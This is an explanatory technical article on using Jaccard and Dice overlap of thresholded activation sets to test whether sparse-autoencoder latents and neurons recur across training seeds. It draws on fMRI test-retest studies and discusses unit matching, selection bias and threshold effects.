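# Jaccard overlap of thresholded activation sets as a reproducibility check for interpretability features

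## What the Jaccard index measures and how brain imaging came to use it

The Jaccard index measures how much two sets overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the number of items in both sets divided by the number of items in at least one of them. The botanist Paul Jaccard published it in 1901 to compare the plant life of different districts in the Alps and the Jura, and it has since spread through ecology, genomics and computer science. Brain-imaging researchers use it to test whether the same parts of a brain are active when a person repeats a task. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, now use it to test whether the same internal parts of a network are active after retraining from a different random start, or at an earlier and a later stage of one training run.

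### Two sets and two coefficients

Let A = {1, 2, 3, 4} and B = {3, 4, 5, 6}. The sets share two members and have six distinct members between them, so the Jaccard index is J = 2/6 = 1/3. The Dice coefficient D, which is twice the number of shared members divided by the sum of the two set sizes, is (2 × 2)/(4 + 4) = 1/2, the same as the fraction of each set that lies in the other. If two sets of n members share n/2 of them, they have 3n/2 distinct members between them, so J is 1/3 for any such n. For J to reach 1/2, sets of equal size must share two-thirds of their members.

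Each coefficient follows from the other. Write a and b for the sizes of the two sets and c for the number of common members. Adding a and b counts the common members twice, so the union has a + b − c members, and

D = 2c / (a + b)

J = c / (a + b − c).

The first line gives a + b = 2c/D. Putting that into the second gives J = c / (2c/D − c), and dividing top and bottom by c leaves J = 1 / (2/D − 1), or

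J = D / (2 − D).

The Dice coefficient D can be calculated from the Jaccard index J as D = 2J / (1 + J). The two are equal at 0 and 1, and J is smaller in between. Because D increases with J, they always rank pairs of sets in the same order, so neither contains information that the other lacks.

J and D do differ in one formal property. 1 − J satisfies the triangle inequality, as a mathematical distance must, so the distance between two sets is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third set. 1 − D can violate this inequality. For example, it is 1 between {x} and {y}, but only 1/3 between each of them and {x, y}, for a total of 2/3.

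Items that belong to neither set don't affect either coefficient, which matters when active items are rare. Suppose a network layer has 10,000 units and each of two runs activates 50 of them, with no unit active in both. Simple percentage agreement would be 99%, because 9,900 units are inactive in both runs, but J would be 0.

### Percent overlap in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. The scanner divides the brain into small volumes called voxels and records a signal from each one over time. An analyst tests whether each voxel's signal rises and falls with the task, and keeps the voxels whose test result passes a threshold. These voxels form the activation map, a set whose size and overlap with other maps depend on the threshold.

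The signals are faint, usually differing by no more than 5% between active and resting states (Maitra, 2010, *A Re-defined and Generalized Percent-Overlap-of-Activation Measure*). Maps of one person doing the same task also vary from session to session. This variation matters in practice because surgeons use such maps to locate areas for movement and speech before removing a tumour.

Two studies around the turn of the century gave brain imaging its first common measure of reproducibility, and both found that the number of active voxels was more reproducible than their locations. Rombouts and colleagues (1998), in *Within-Subject Reproducibility of Visual Activation Patterns with Functional Magnetic-Resonance-Imaging*, scanned ten healthy people during visual stimulation, twice in one session and a third time between an hour and two weeks later. The number of active voxels was 90% reproducible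 within the session and 88% across sessions, while the overlap in the voxels themselves was 74% and 64%. Machielsen and colleagues (2000), in *fMRI of visual encoding*, gave ten people the more demanding task of memorising complex pictures and found a wider gap. The number of active voxels was 72% reproducible within a session and 63% across sessions, but the overlap was only 49% and 36%.

Their measure, the "percent overlap of activation", divides the number of voxels active in both scans by the average number active in each. This is the Dice coefficient, as a reviewer pointed out to Maitra. The four overlaps convert to Jaccard values of about 0.59, 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. These values are approximate because the overlaps are averages over people and the conversion is not linear. *Functional PET/MRI reveals active inhibition of neuronal activity during optogenetic activation*, which compares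 two kinds of scan, still reports percent overlap using the Dice formula. Other authors print Jaccard values as percentages, so readers have to check the formula before comparing published figures.

### Maitra's Jaccard version

Maitra proposed replacing the Dice coefficient (D) with the Jaccard index (J), partly because earlier work had found that D suffers from "aliasing", meaning that quite different inputs can produce nearly the same value. This seems a weak reason to prefer J. Since J depends on D alone, any two pairs of maps that tie on one coefficient also tie on the other. Converting D to J widens differences where D is above about 0.59 but narrows them below that, where many fMRI results lie.

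The better argument for J is that it is easy to interpret. It is the probability that a voxel chosen at random from those active in at least one of two sessions was active in both.

Maitra illustrates the difference with two hypothetical maps of 360,448 voxels each. One has 3,604 active voxels (1%) and the other has 10,813 (3%). If 1,081 voxels are active in both, then 13,336 are active in at least one, so J = 1,081/13,336 = 0.081 and D = 0.150. If the maps stay the same size but share 3,243 active voxels, the union shrinks to 11,174, J rises to 0.29 and D rises to 0.45. D triples, in proportion to the number of shared voxels, while J grows about 3.6 times because the union also shrinks. Maitra considers the growth in J the more accurate measure of the improvement.

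In the same example, a respectable result also looks poor because the maps differ so much in size. J cannot exceed 3,604/10,813, or 0.33, the value it would take if the smaller map lay wholly inside the larger. The score of 0.29 is therefore close to the maximum, and 90% of the smaller map recurs in the larger. How far either score exceeds chance has to be calculated separately.

Maitra's real data came from a right-handed man who tapped finger against thumb in a scanner, in twelve sessions for each hand over two months. Each session had eight rounds of 32 seconds of tapping and 32 seconds of rest. Twelve sessions make 66 pairs for each hand. The right-hand pair with the most overlap, sessions 2 and 3, had a J of 0.524. The left-hand pairs ranged from 0.002 (sessions 8 and 11) to 0.361 (sessions 2 and 9).

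Sixty-six numbers need a summary. The obvious candidate, the voxels active in every session divided by those active in any, would often be too small to be of use. Maitra instead arranged the pairwise scores for M sessions in a square matrix, with 1s on the diagonal, and took its largest eigenvalue λ, borrowing the idea from principal components analysis, where the largest eigenvalue shows how much of the variation in the data lies along a single direction. The summary is

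(λ − 1) / (M − 1).

The summary is 0 when no two sessions overlap (λ = 1) and 1 when all the maps are identical (λ = M). When every pair has the same score, the summary equals that score, so it can reasonably be read on the same scale as an ordinary J. The summary was 0.244 for the right hand and 0.187 for the left.

Maitra looked for outlying sessions by leaving out one at a time and testing whether the summary rose by more than the variation among sessions would explain. For the right hand, sessions 10 and 11 were moderate outliers, significant at a false discovery rate of 5% but not at 1%, and removing both raised the summary to 0.287. For the left hand, session 11 was a moderate outlier and session 8 an extreme one. Removing both raised the summary to 0.219, still below the right hand's figure for all twelve sessions, so outliers do not explain the whole difference between the hands.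 The same sessions were outliers under two stricter activation thresholds.

In session 8, most of the activity in the motor areas was on the left side of the brain, which controls the right hand. Maitra wondered whether the man had used his right hand out of habit for part of the session. The data can't show whether he did, but if so, the scanner worked properly and the overlap was low because he was doing a different task.

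Morrison, Churchill and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability of Task-Based fMRI for Preoperative Planning*, report that most fMRI test-retest studies measure spatial overlap with Dice and Jaccard coefficients, but add that these alone do not fully describe reliability. Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack (2024), in *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates*, likewise distinguish agreement between thresholded maps from agreement in signal size.

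Scores also vary a great deal with the quantity being mapped. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* reports scans of people whose learned cues either matched or conflicted with the required action. In the developmental sample, about 34–35% of the significant voxels overlapped between test and retest when either condition was mapped alone. When the difference between the two conditions was mapped, J was close to 0. A difference map can therefore have a low J even when both of the maps being compared show moderate overlap between test and retest.

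### Neurons, latents and training runs

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For each piece of input, a neuron produces a number called its activation. In a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The units whose activations exceed a threshold form the active-unit set, the counterpart of a brain activation map.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret. Many of them are polysemantic, which means, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, that they respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. Researchers therefore often work with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*,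 write it in two lines:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here h is the list of activations at one place in the model and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The W's and b's are numbers the SAE learns, and σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. It has an activation on every token and a decoder direction, which is the column of W_dec that it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to that activation. In their main experiments, on the small language model GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues used SAEs that had 16,384 latents and kept only the 64 largest activations on each token. Researchers hope that a latent, unlike a neuron, will correspond to one recognisable concept.

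A model's initial weights are random, and the order of its training data usually is too. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so training with two different seeds gives two independent runs. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point during training.

Researchers can vary the seed used to train the language model or the seed used to train the SAE. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 additional language model training runs, which bring the total to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model and data fixed and changed only the SAE's seed. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds.

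A second brain scan of the same person differs from the first, partly because of measurement noise, but a saved network that processes the same text twice produces the same activations, apart from rounding. Repeating the measurement would therefore give a J of 1 and would not test reproducibility. The variation that matters here comes from training. If a researcher reports a latent that is active on expressions of doubt, and no such latent appears when a colleague retrains the SAE with another seed, then the finding depended at least partly on the original seed. A reproducibility check across seeds is meant to establish that a finding comes from the model, the data and the method, and would recur with another seed. It cannot establish that the interpretation is correct, because a faulty method may produce the same error with every seed. A comparison between checkpoints instead measures how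 much of the active set has lasted as the network changed.

### Three claims behind one score

People who report an overlap between runs may mean that the same units are active in both, that both represent the same structure, or that both perform the same computation. Any one of these claims can be true when another is false.

Two runs can represent the same structure with different units. For example, one SAE may cover a plane in activation space with directions pointing north and east, while another uses northeast and northwest. Both pairs span the same plane, but they have no direction in common. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAE latents that hardly ever reappeared under a new seed still spanned, as a group, a region of activation space that did reappear.

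Different units can also perform nearly the same function. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on small samples of activations from Google's model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, 2% of features had a counterpart in the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the language model predicted the next token nearly as well with the 5-million-token SAE as with the reference. Conversely, two runs with identical active-unit sets may still compute different things, because the sets record only which units passed the threshold, not how strongly they fired or how later layers used them. Checking whether the runs compute the same thing requires a functional test, in which the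 researcher keeps, removes or exchanges the units and observes the model's output.

A Jaccard score on active-unit sets directly tests only the first claim, that the same units are active, and it requires a rule for what counts as the same unit. In brain imaging, a voxel's position identifies it in both scans once the analyst has aligned them. An SAE latent has only a number in a list, and two SAEs can learn identical dictionaries in a different order.

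## Defining the sets and matching units between runs

A network's activations on a stretch of text form a table, with a row for each token and a column for each unit. Here is a corner of such a table for an invented SAE:

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| bank | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| loan | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

With a threshold of zero, the row for "bank" gives the active-unit set {1, 4}, a set of latents. The column for latent 4 gives the firing set {bank, loan}, a set of tokens. Papers describe the Jaccard index of either kind of set as an overlap of activations. But J between two active-unit sets measures how much two runs use the same units for one input, while J between two firing sets measures how much two units respond to the same inputs.

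Both calculations require the researcher to recognise when the two sets share a member. This is possible for tokens whenever both runs process the same text, tokenized the same way. J between the firing sets of any two latents therefore has a clear meaning even if the latents come from different runs, although the researcher must still decide which pairs to compare. For sets of units, J has a clear meaning only if both sets come from the same network or the units have been matched between networks.

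*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares sets of neurons inside one fixed copy of the language model BERT, each set linked to detecting text from a particular AI text generator. The neurons need no matching, because neuron 500, for example, is the same neuron in every set. J between the sets ranges from 0.00 to 0.24. The sets for two of the generators, MPT and GPT-2, share 12 neurons and have a J of 0.120, so together they contain about 100 distinct neurons.

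### Why unit numbers do not carry over

A latent's index is arbitrary, unlike a voxel's position. Paulo and Belrose show this by randomly reordering the rows of a trained SAE's encoder matrix and rearranging the decoder's columns to match. The shuffled copy computes the same function with the same latents, but they are numbered differently. Neurons in the hidden layer of an ordinary feedforward network can be renumbered in the same way, provided each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move together.

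Suppose the SAE has 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active on each token. If a researcher compares raw latent numbers between the original and the shuffled copy, each number in one active-unit set has a 64/16,384 chance of appearing in the other, so the two sets share 64 × 64/16,384 = 0.25 numbers on average. The expected J is about 0.002, the same as for two unrelated sets of this size, and J is exactly 0 on roughly 78% of tokens. Once the researcher undoes the shuffle, both sets contain the same 64 latents on every token and J is 1.

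When two SAEs start from the same initial weights, a latent may keep the same number in both. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs from one starting point for this reason, varying only choices such as the learning rate or the order of the data. But a common start does not guarantee that latents with the same number end up doing the same thing. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, Noël compared the text positions where each latent fired most strongly, up to six per latent, and found an average J of only 0.141 between latents with the same number in different SAEs.

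Starting runs from the same initialization can also make their agreement look more general than it is. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection. Paulo and Belrose suspect that another team's success in aligning Gemma Scope latents from neighbouring layers depended on this shared seed.

Researchers can also compare networks without matching their units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selects, in each of six models, the 0.1% of neurons that contribute most to each task, and calculates J between every pair of tasks within that model. The rows and columns of the resulting table are the same tasks for every model, so the tables can be correlated directly. This tests whether two models divide their neurons among tasks in a similar pattern, but it cannot show which neuron in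 one model corresponds to a given neuron in another.

### Rules for matching

Most matching rules start from a table of similarities between every latent in run A and every latent in run B. For two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, the usual similarity is the cosine between decoder directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with hundreds of dimensions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) notes that two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035. Even the closest match among 16,384 random candidates would typically have a cosine just under 0.2.

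The simplest matching rule is a cut-off. Gerasimov and colleagues count a latent as reappearing if its decoder cosine with at least one latent in the other run is 0.7 or higher. That is far above chance, but it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between the two directions. This relies on the assumption that direction alone identifies a latent. The yes-or-no result for each latent is enough to count reappearances, but not to compute J on active-unit sets, because one latent may have several partners above the cut-off.

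If each latent is matched to the most similar latent in the other run, several latents can share the same match, so J can depend on which run the researcher starts from. Suppose latents a₁, a₂ and a₃ are active in run A, and b₁ and b₂ in run B. If the best match is b₁ for both a₁ and a₂, and b₂ for a₃, then translating A's set into B's numbering gives {b₁, b₂} and a J of 1. In the other direction, b₁ and b₂ have only one best match each. If these are a₁ and a₃, B's set becomes {a₁, a₃} and J is 2/3. Noël avoids this problem by keeping only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each latent is the other's best match, but this leaves more latents unmatched.

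The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Take two latents in each run, with these cosines:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both a₁ and a₂ have b₁ as their best match. Pairing a₁ with b₁ would leave a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.00. The algorithm instead pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total of 1.65, so a₁ is not paired with its best match. The rule assumes that each latent has exactly one counterpart. When the dictionaries are the same size, it pairs every latent, including those with no real counterpart, so researchers usually apply a cut-off afterwards.

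One-to-one matching also fails when a latent from one run is split into several in another. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) allow fractional matches, which spread each latent's activation energy (its average squared activation) over several partners. In one pair of SAEs trained on a small story-writing model, a latent for family words such as "mom" and "dad" had 98.75% of its energy assigned to a single partner, but that energy made up only 54.76% of the partner's total. These fractions describe the correspondence better than a forced pair, but an ordinary Jaccard index cannot use them because it treats each latent as either in a set or not.

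Under any matching rule, the researcher must decide whether to count latents that have no match. Suppose each run has 64 active latents on a token, of which 20 have counterparts in the other dictionary, and 16 of those counterparts are active too. Counting every active latent gives J = 16/(64 + 64 − 16) = 0.14. Leaving out the unmatched latents gives J = 16/(20 + 20 − 16) = 0.67. The higher figure describes only the part of the dictionary that recurs, so it overstates how far the runs agree overall.

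Decoder cosine works only when both SAEs write into the same activation space. If the language models come from different seeds, their coordinates are arbitrary, and a cosine between directions from the two models is meaningless. The researcher can instead run both models on the same text and pair latents whose activations correlate or whose firing sets overlap. This assumes that the text contains enough examples of whatever each latent responds to. A latent that fires only twice in the sample can match almost any other latent, which is presumably why *SharedSAE* (2026) requires both latents to fire at least ten times before pairing them.

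### How many latents recur between seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random initial weights differed. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between the SAEs, once by decoder directions and once by encoder directions, which determine what each latent responds to. They counted a latent as shared only if both assignments gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

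By this test, 42% of the latents were shared. The similarities fell into two clusters, one for close pairs and one for "orphans" that the algorithm had paired with largely unrelated latents. With nine seeds instead of two, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from a larger model and a larger dictionary (131,000 latents). Adding latents in Pythia lowered the shared fraction for the same model, so dictionary size probably accounts for part of the gap between 42% and 30%.

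These fractions are Dice coefficients, because both dictionaries in a pair have the same size and the matching is one-to-one. The corresponding Jaccard indices for whole dictionaries are about 0.27 and 0.18. J on the active-unit sets for a particular token could be higher or lower, depending on how often the shared latents fire. In Pythia, the most frequently active latents had counterparts in all eight other runs and the rarest had none, but many orphans fired more often than the typical shared latent.

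Some orphans were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher could have interpreted the first latent correctly and still failed to find it after retraining.

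Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same shared fraction with one-to-one and best-match pairing, because the Hungarian algorithm had paired most latents with their nearest neighbours. Other requirements in the matching rule can change the result far more, so a reported share of recurring features means little without that rule. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on images of handwritten digits, using three seeds. In one standard set-up, 48.28% of latents had a best match above 0.7 by decoder cosine alone, but only 1.74% passed a stricter test that required the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. Their calculation also used the absolute value of the cosine, so latents that write in opposite directions could count as a match.

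### Similar directions and similar activity

Decoder matching assumes that latents with similar directions are active on similar inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that nothing guarantees this. Their measure of activation similarity multiplies the activations hⱼ and hₖ of two latents on each input, averages the products, and scales the result:

ρ = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²]).

Here E is the average over inputs. Activations are never negative in their setting, so ρ runs from 0, when the latents are never active together, to 1, when their activations are always proportional. They prove that decoder cosine can be 1 while ρ is 0, and the reverse, even when the SAE reconstructs the model's activations perfectly.

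For example, suppose a model's activations on four tokens all point in the same direction, with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4. An SAE can represent them with two latents that share this decoder direction, a "weak" one that fires on the first two tokens and a "strong" one that fires on the last two. If two runs both learn this pair, the weak latent of one run and the strong latent of the other have a decoder cosine of 1, but they fire on no common tokens, so ρ and J are both 0. The correct pairs also have a decoder cosine of 1, so decoder matching cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones.

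In the reverse case, the activations point north-east with the same four strengths. One latent's decoder vector points north and another's points east, and both latents fire on every token in proportion to the activation's strength. Their firing sets are identical, so J is 1. Their ρ is also 1, but their decoder cosine is 0. Matching latents by their activations therefore can't distinguish the right pairing from the wrong one here.

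The proof specifies the latents' activations directly and does not show whether an ordinary SAE would learn them. It rules out any general guarantee that the two similarities agree, but how often they disagree in trained SAEs is an empirical question. Noël's comparison of Gemma Scope SAEs suggests that they are related but far from interchangeable. Noël paired latents from SAEs of different width or sparsity by mutual nearest neighbour, with a cosine above 0.70. The median cosines in the two comparisons were 0.90 and 0.87, so most pairs pointed in nearly the same direction. Yet the sets of six positions where the paired latents fired most strongly had an average J of only 0.404 and 0.361. Two sets of six have a J of 0.33 if they share three positions and 0.50 if they share four.

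The two latents in a pair were more likely to activate most strongly at the same position when their directions were closer. This happened about 11% of the time when their cosine was between 0.50 and 0.60, and more than half the time when it was above 0.90.

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with decoder cosine across successive layers of Pythia-160M. The study identified 38,125 cases in which two earlier latents together predicted a later one and removing one of the two strongly changed the later latent. In 88% of these cases, neither earlier latent had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the later one. These results concern cause and effect within one model, so they are not direct evidence about seeds, but they are another reason not to treat decoder cosine as a general measure of whether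 latents are related.

### Matching and scoring on the same inputs

If a researcher pairs latents from two runs because they fire together on some text, and then measures their overlap on the same text, the score partly reflects how the pairs were chosen.

If two runs have nothing in common and every latent fires on 10 tokens chosen at random from 1,000, J between a latent from one run and a latent from the other averages about 0.005. But a researcher who searches 16,384 latents in the second run for the one with the highest J to a given latent in the first will usually find one that shares three tokens with it, for a J of 3/17, or about 0.18. On a fresh 1,000 tokens, J for that pair would again average about 0.005. Matching units because they fire together on a text also inflates the overlap between the two runs' active-unit sets for that text.

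Searching more candidates for a match raises the best overlap expected by chance. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) encounters this difficulty when comparing groups of vocabulary tokens associated with features in different runs, rather than firing sets. With null groups, the best J found in each search had a median of 0.059 and exceeded about 0.11 in 1% of searches. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), even untrained SAEs matched human-labelled concepts better as their dictionaries grew, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match.

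The remedy is to match units on one part of the text and score them on another, preferably split by document so that neighbouring tokens don't end up in both. Matching on decoder directions and then scoring activations also separates the two steps. If a study does neither, readers can treat its result as an upper limit. *SharedSAE* describes its own best-match comparison as an upper limit, because letting latents share partners can't give a lower correlation than a one-to-one assignment would.

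A low score after such a search is more informative than a high one, because the search favours agreement. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the firing sets of two ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds on the small model Pythia-70M. For 68% of latents, even the best match in the other SAE had a J below 0.1. Short training may partly explain this result, since these SAEs learned from only about 200,000 tokens, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that match rates between seeds rise with training length.

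### Two matchings compared on CLIP

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested how much the result depends on what the matching is based on. They trained six kinds of SAE and their own method, ConSDL, on activations from the image-processing half of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. ConSDL replaces the SAE's encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. They ran each method with three seeds and a dictionary of 12,288 latents, with about 128 active at a time.

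They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between seeds, once by decoder cosine and once by the cosine between the latents' "footprints". A latent's footprint is the list of its average activations on each of 50,000 images. The table gives the average similarity of the paired latents under each matching.

| Method | Decoder cosine, matched by decoder | Decoder cosine, matched by footprint | Footprint cosine, matched by decoder | Footprint cosine, matched by footprint |
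|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.525 | 0.496 | 0.595 | 0.615 |
| TopK | 0.558 | 0.525 | 0.696 | 0.715 |
| BatchTopK | 0.480 | 0.428 | 0.524 | 0.575 |
| Matryoshka | 0.271 | 0.189 | 0.243 | 0.290 |
| MP-SAE | 0.694 | 0.644 | 0.653 | 0.672 |
| iSAE | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.624 | 0.634 |
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.838 | 0.844 |

Every method scores higher on a similarity measure when units are matched on that measure, because the algorithm looks for the assignment that maximises it. The choice of matching matters most where reproducibility is already poor. For Matryoshka SAEs, whose latents recur least, decoder cosine falls by almost a third when the matching uses footprints instead. For ConSDL, the difference is about 0.01 on either measure.

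The ranking of the methods is nearly the same under both matchings, though Choi and colleagues conclude that it does not change at all. ConSDL comes first throughout, but MP-SAE is ahead of iSAE on decoder cosine when latents are matched by decoder and behind it when they are matched by footprint. Footprints are a coarse measure of activity because they average over each image. Two latents that respond to different parts of the same images can have similar footprints even if their firing sets, counted patch by patch, barely overlap.

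Choi and colleagues also correlated the activations of paired latents across individual inputs, a finer measure that separates MP-SAE and iSAE much more clearly. Under decoder matching, the two methods have almost the same decoder cosine (0.694 and 0.683), but the average correlation is 0.276 for MP-SAE and 0.588 for iSAE. Matching by footprint hardly changes the correlations, which become 0.288 and 0.588. MP-SAE's dictionary directions recur between seeds about as well as iSAE's, but the corresponding latents are much less consistent in when they activate.

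## Choosing the activity threshold and repeating the comparison without one

After matching the units, the researcher has to choose a threshold for counting a unit as active, because activations and test statistics are continuous but J is computed from yes-or-no labels. Changing the threshold can change J by a factor of several, even if the underlying values stay the same.

### What each rule holds constant

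Suppose four matched latents have activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some token in run A, and 3, 4, 5 and 6 in run B. Every activation is higher by 2 in run B, but the latents' order is the same. If the researcher counts a latent as active when its activation is above 3.5, run A has one active latent and run B has that latent and two others, so J is 1/3. If the researcher instead keeps the two strongest latents in each run, the sets are identical and J is 1.

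A fixed threshold such as 3.5 holds the required strength constant and lets the number of active units vary. This makes sense only if activations in both runs are on the same scale, which may not be true of two SAEs. Doubling a latent's activations while halving the length of its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* therefore gives every decoder direction a length of 1 before comparing activations between SAEs.

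Brain imaging studies usually set the threshold by significance level, which holds constant the chance that a voxel with no real response will pass. The number of voxels that pass still depends on the amount of data, because more data make weaker responses detectable. *Test-retest reliability of task-based and resting-state blood oxygen level dependence* (Holiga, Sambataro and colleagues, 2018) analysed scans of about 30 healthy people who performed eight tasks on two visits, two weeks apart. In a task with monetary rewards, 893 voxels showed significant activation across the group on the first visit and 1,791 on the second. Pooling the visits raised the number to 13,551 because the test had twice as much data, not because the brains had become more active. The difference in set size between the visits also limits their overlap, since J cannot exceed 0.50 for sets of 893 and 1,791 voxels.

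Keeping a fixed number or percentage of the strongest units makes the two sets equal in size, so J can reach 1. The selected units also stay the same if every unit is strengthened equally. But this rule selects the same number of units even from pure noise, and it hides the difference when one run uses twice as many units as the other.

Counting every non-zero activation avoids having to choose a threshold. This method works for an SAE with a ReLU, which keeps latents with positive encoder scores (their values before any cut-off) and sets the others to zero, but it counts an activation of 0.001 as much as one of 10. It is of little use for the neurons of many language models, because their smooth activation functions almost never produce an exact zero.

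Some SAEs have a stricter cut-off than zero built in. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest positive encoder scores on each token, so the number of active latents is nearly always the same, but the score a latent needs to be active varies from token to token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and applies it to every token, so the number of active latents varies. Two runs with different seeds may learn different thresholds for otherwise matching latents, so "non-zero" can be a stricter test in one run than in the other.

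### Small differences at the line

J does not depend on how far a latent's activation is from the threshold. With a threshold of 3.1, a latent with activations of 3.11 in one run and 3.09 in the other is in the union but not the intersection. A latent with activations of 10 and 0 has the same effect on J.

Suppose two runs share 40 strongly active latents. Another 10 are just above the threshold in run A and just below it in run B, and 10 more are just above it in run B and just below it in run A. J is 40/60, or 0.67. If the 20 activations just below the threshold rose by a few hundredths, J would be 1. But J would still be 0.67 if those 20 latents were instead strongly active in one run and silent in the other, so a reader can't distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

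### Two maps with a correlation of 0.8

The effect of the threshold is easiest to calculate for two maps whose values are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Keeping the top half of each map sets the threshold at 0. To calculate the Jaccard overlap, J, we need the proportion of units that are above 0 in both maps.

Write X for a unit's value in the first map. Its value in the second can be written as Y = 0.8X + 0.6Z, where Z is an independent normal variable with the same mean and standard deviation as X. On a graph with X and Z as its axes, the units scatter evenly in every direction around the centre. Those with X above 0 fill one half of the graph. Those with Y above 0 fill another half, tilted from the first by the angle whose cosine is 0.8, which is 36.9 degrees. The two halves overlap in a wedge of 180 − 36.9 = 143.1 degrees, which contains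 143.1/360 = 0.398 of all units. For any correlation ρ, the same argument gives

P(both above 0) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

Each set contains half the units, and a fraction 0.398 of all units are in both sets. Their union therefore contains a fraction 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.398 = 0.602 of the units, and J = 0.398/0.602 = 0.66.

Stricter thresholds have no such simple formula, but numerical integration gives these values:

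| Units kept in each map | Threshold, in standard deviations | Share of each set found in the other | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0 | 80% | 0.66 |
| Top 10% | 1.28 | 56% | 0.39 |
| Top 1% | 2.33 | 38% | 0.23 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.09 | 26% | 0.15 |

The maps are the same in every row. J falls as the threshold rises because most units that pass a high threshold pass it narrowly, and their values in the other map tend to be closer to the average. A unit's expected value in the second map is 0.8 times its value in the first, so it needs a value of 2.91 in the first to have an even chance of passing the top-1% threshold of 2.33 in the second. Only 18% of the units in the top 1% are that high. When the threshold is 0, every unit above it in one map has a better than even chance of being above it in the other.

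Two studies that report J values of 0.66 and 0.23 may have found equally reproducible maps if they used different activity thresholds. The lower value isn't weaker evidence of agreement, because chance overlap falls even faster than J as the threshold rises, from 0.33 for the top half of activations to about 0.005 for the top 1%.

Raising the threshold can increase J as well as reduce it. Suppose 1% of voxels have a value of 10 in both maps and the rest contain unrelated noise around 0. A threshold of 0 includes about half the noise voxels in each map and gives a J of about 0.34, while a threshold of 5 selects only the strong voxels and gives a J of 1. The effect depends on whether a gap separates the active units' values from the rest or the values form a continuous range.

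### Brain scans at several thresholds

In the brain-imaging paper *Thresholds in fMRI studies*, Stevens, D'Arcy and colleagues (2013) scanned eight people repeatedly during a finger-tapping task. Overlap varied greatly with the threshold, and the variation depended strongly on the person.

*Reliability of fMRI*, a conference paper by Stevens, Beyea and colleagues, gives more detail on eight finger-tapping volunteers, whom they scanned twice, one to seven days apart. They calculated each person's Dice coefficient over a wide range of thresholds, varying the threshold separately for each scan. With no threshold, the whole brain counts as active and overlap is 100%. The group average fell steadily from there as the thresholds rose. But most individual pairs of scans had at least one local peak, where overlap was higher than at neighbouring thresholds, and some had as many as three. One person's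 overlap peaked at a t-value (the test statistic for each voxel) of 12.5 in one scan and 11 in the other. The peaks ranged from 4.5 to 19 across people, so they disappeared in the average.

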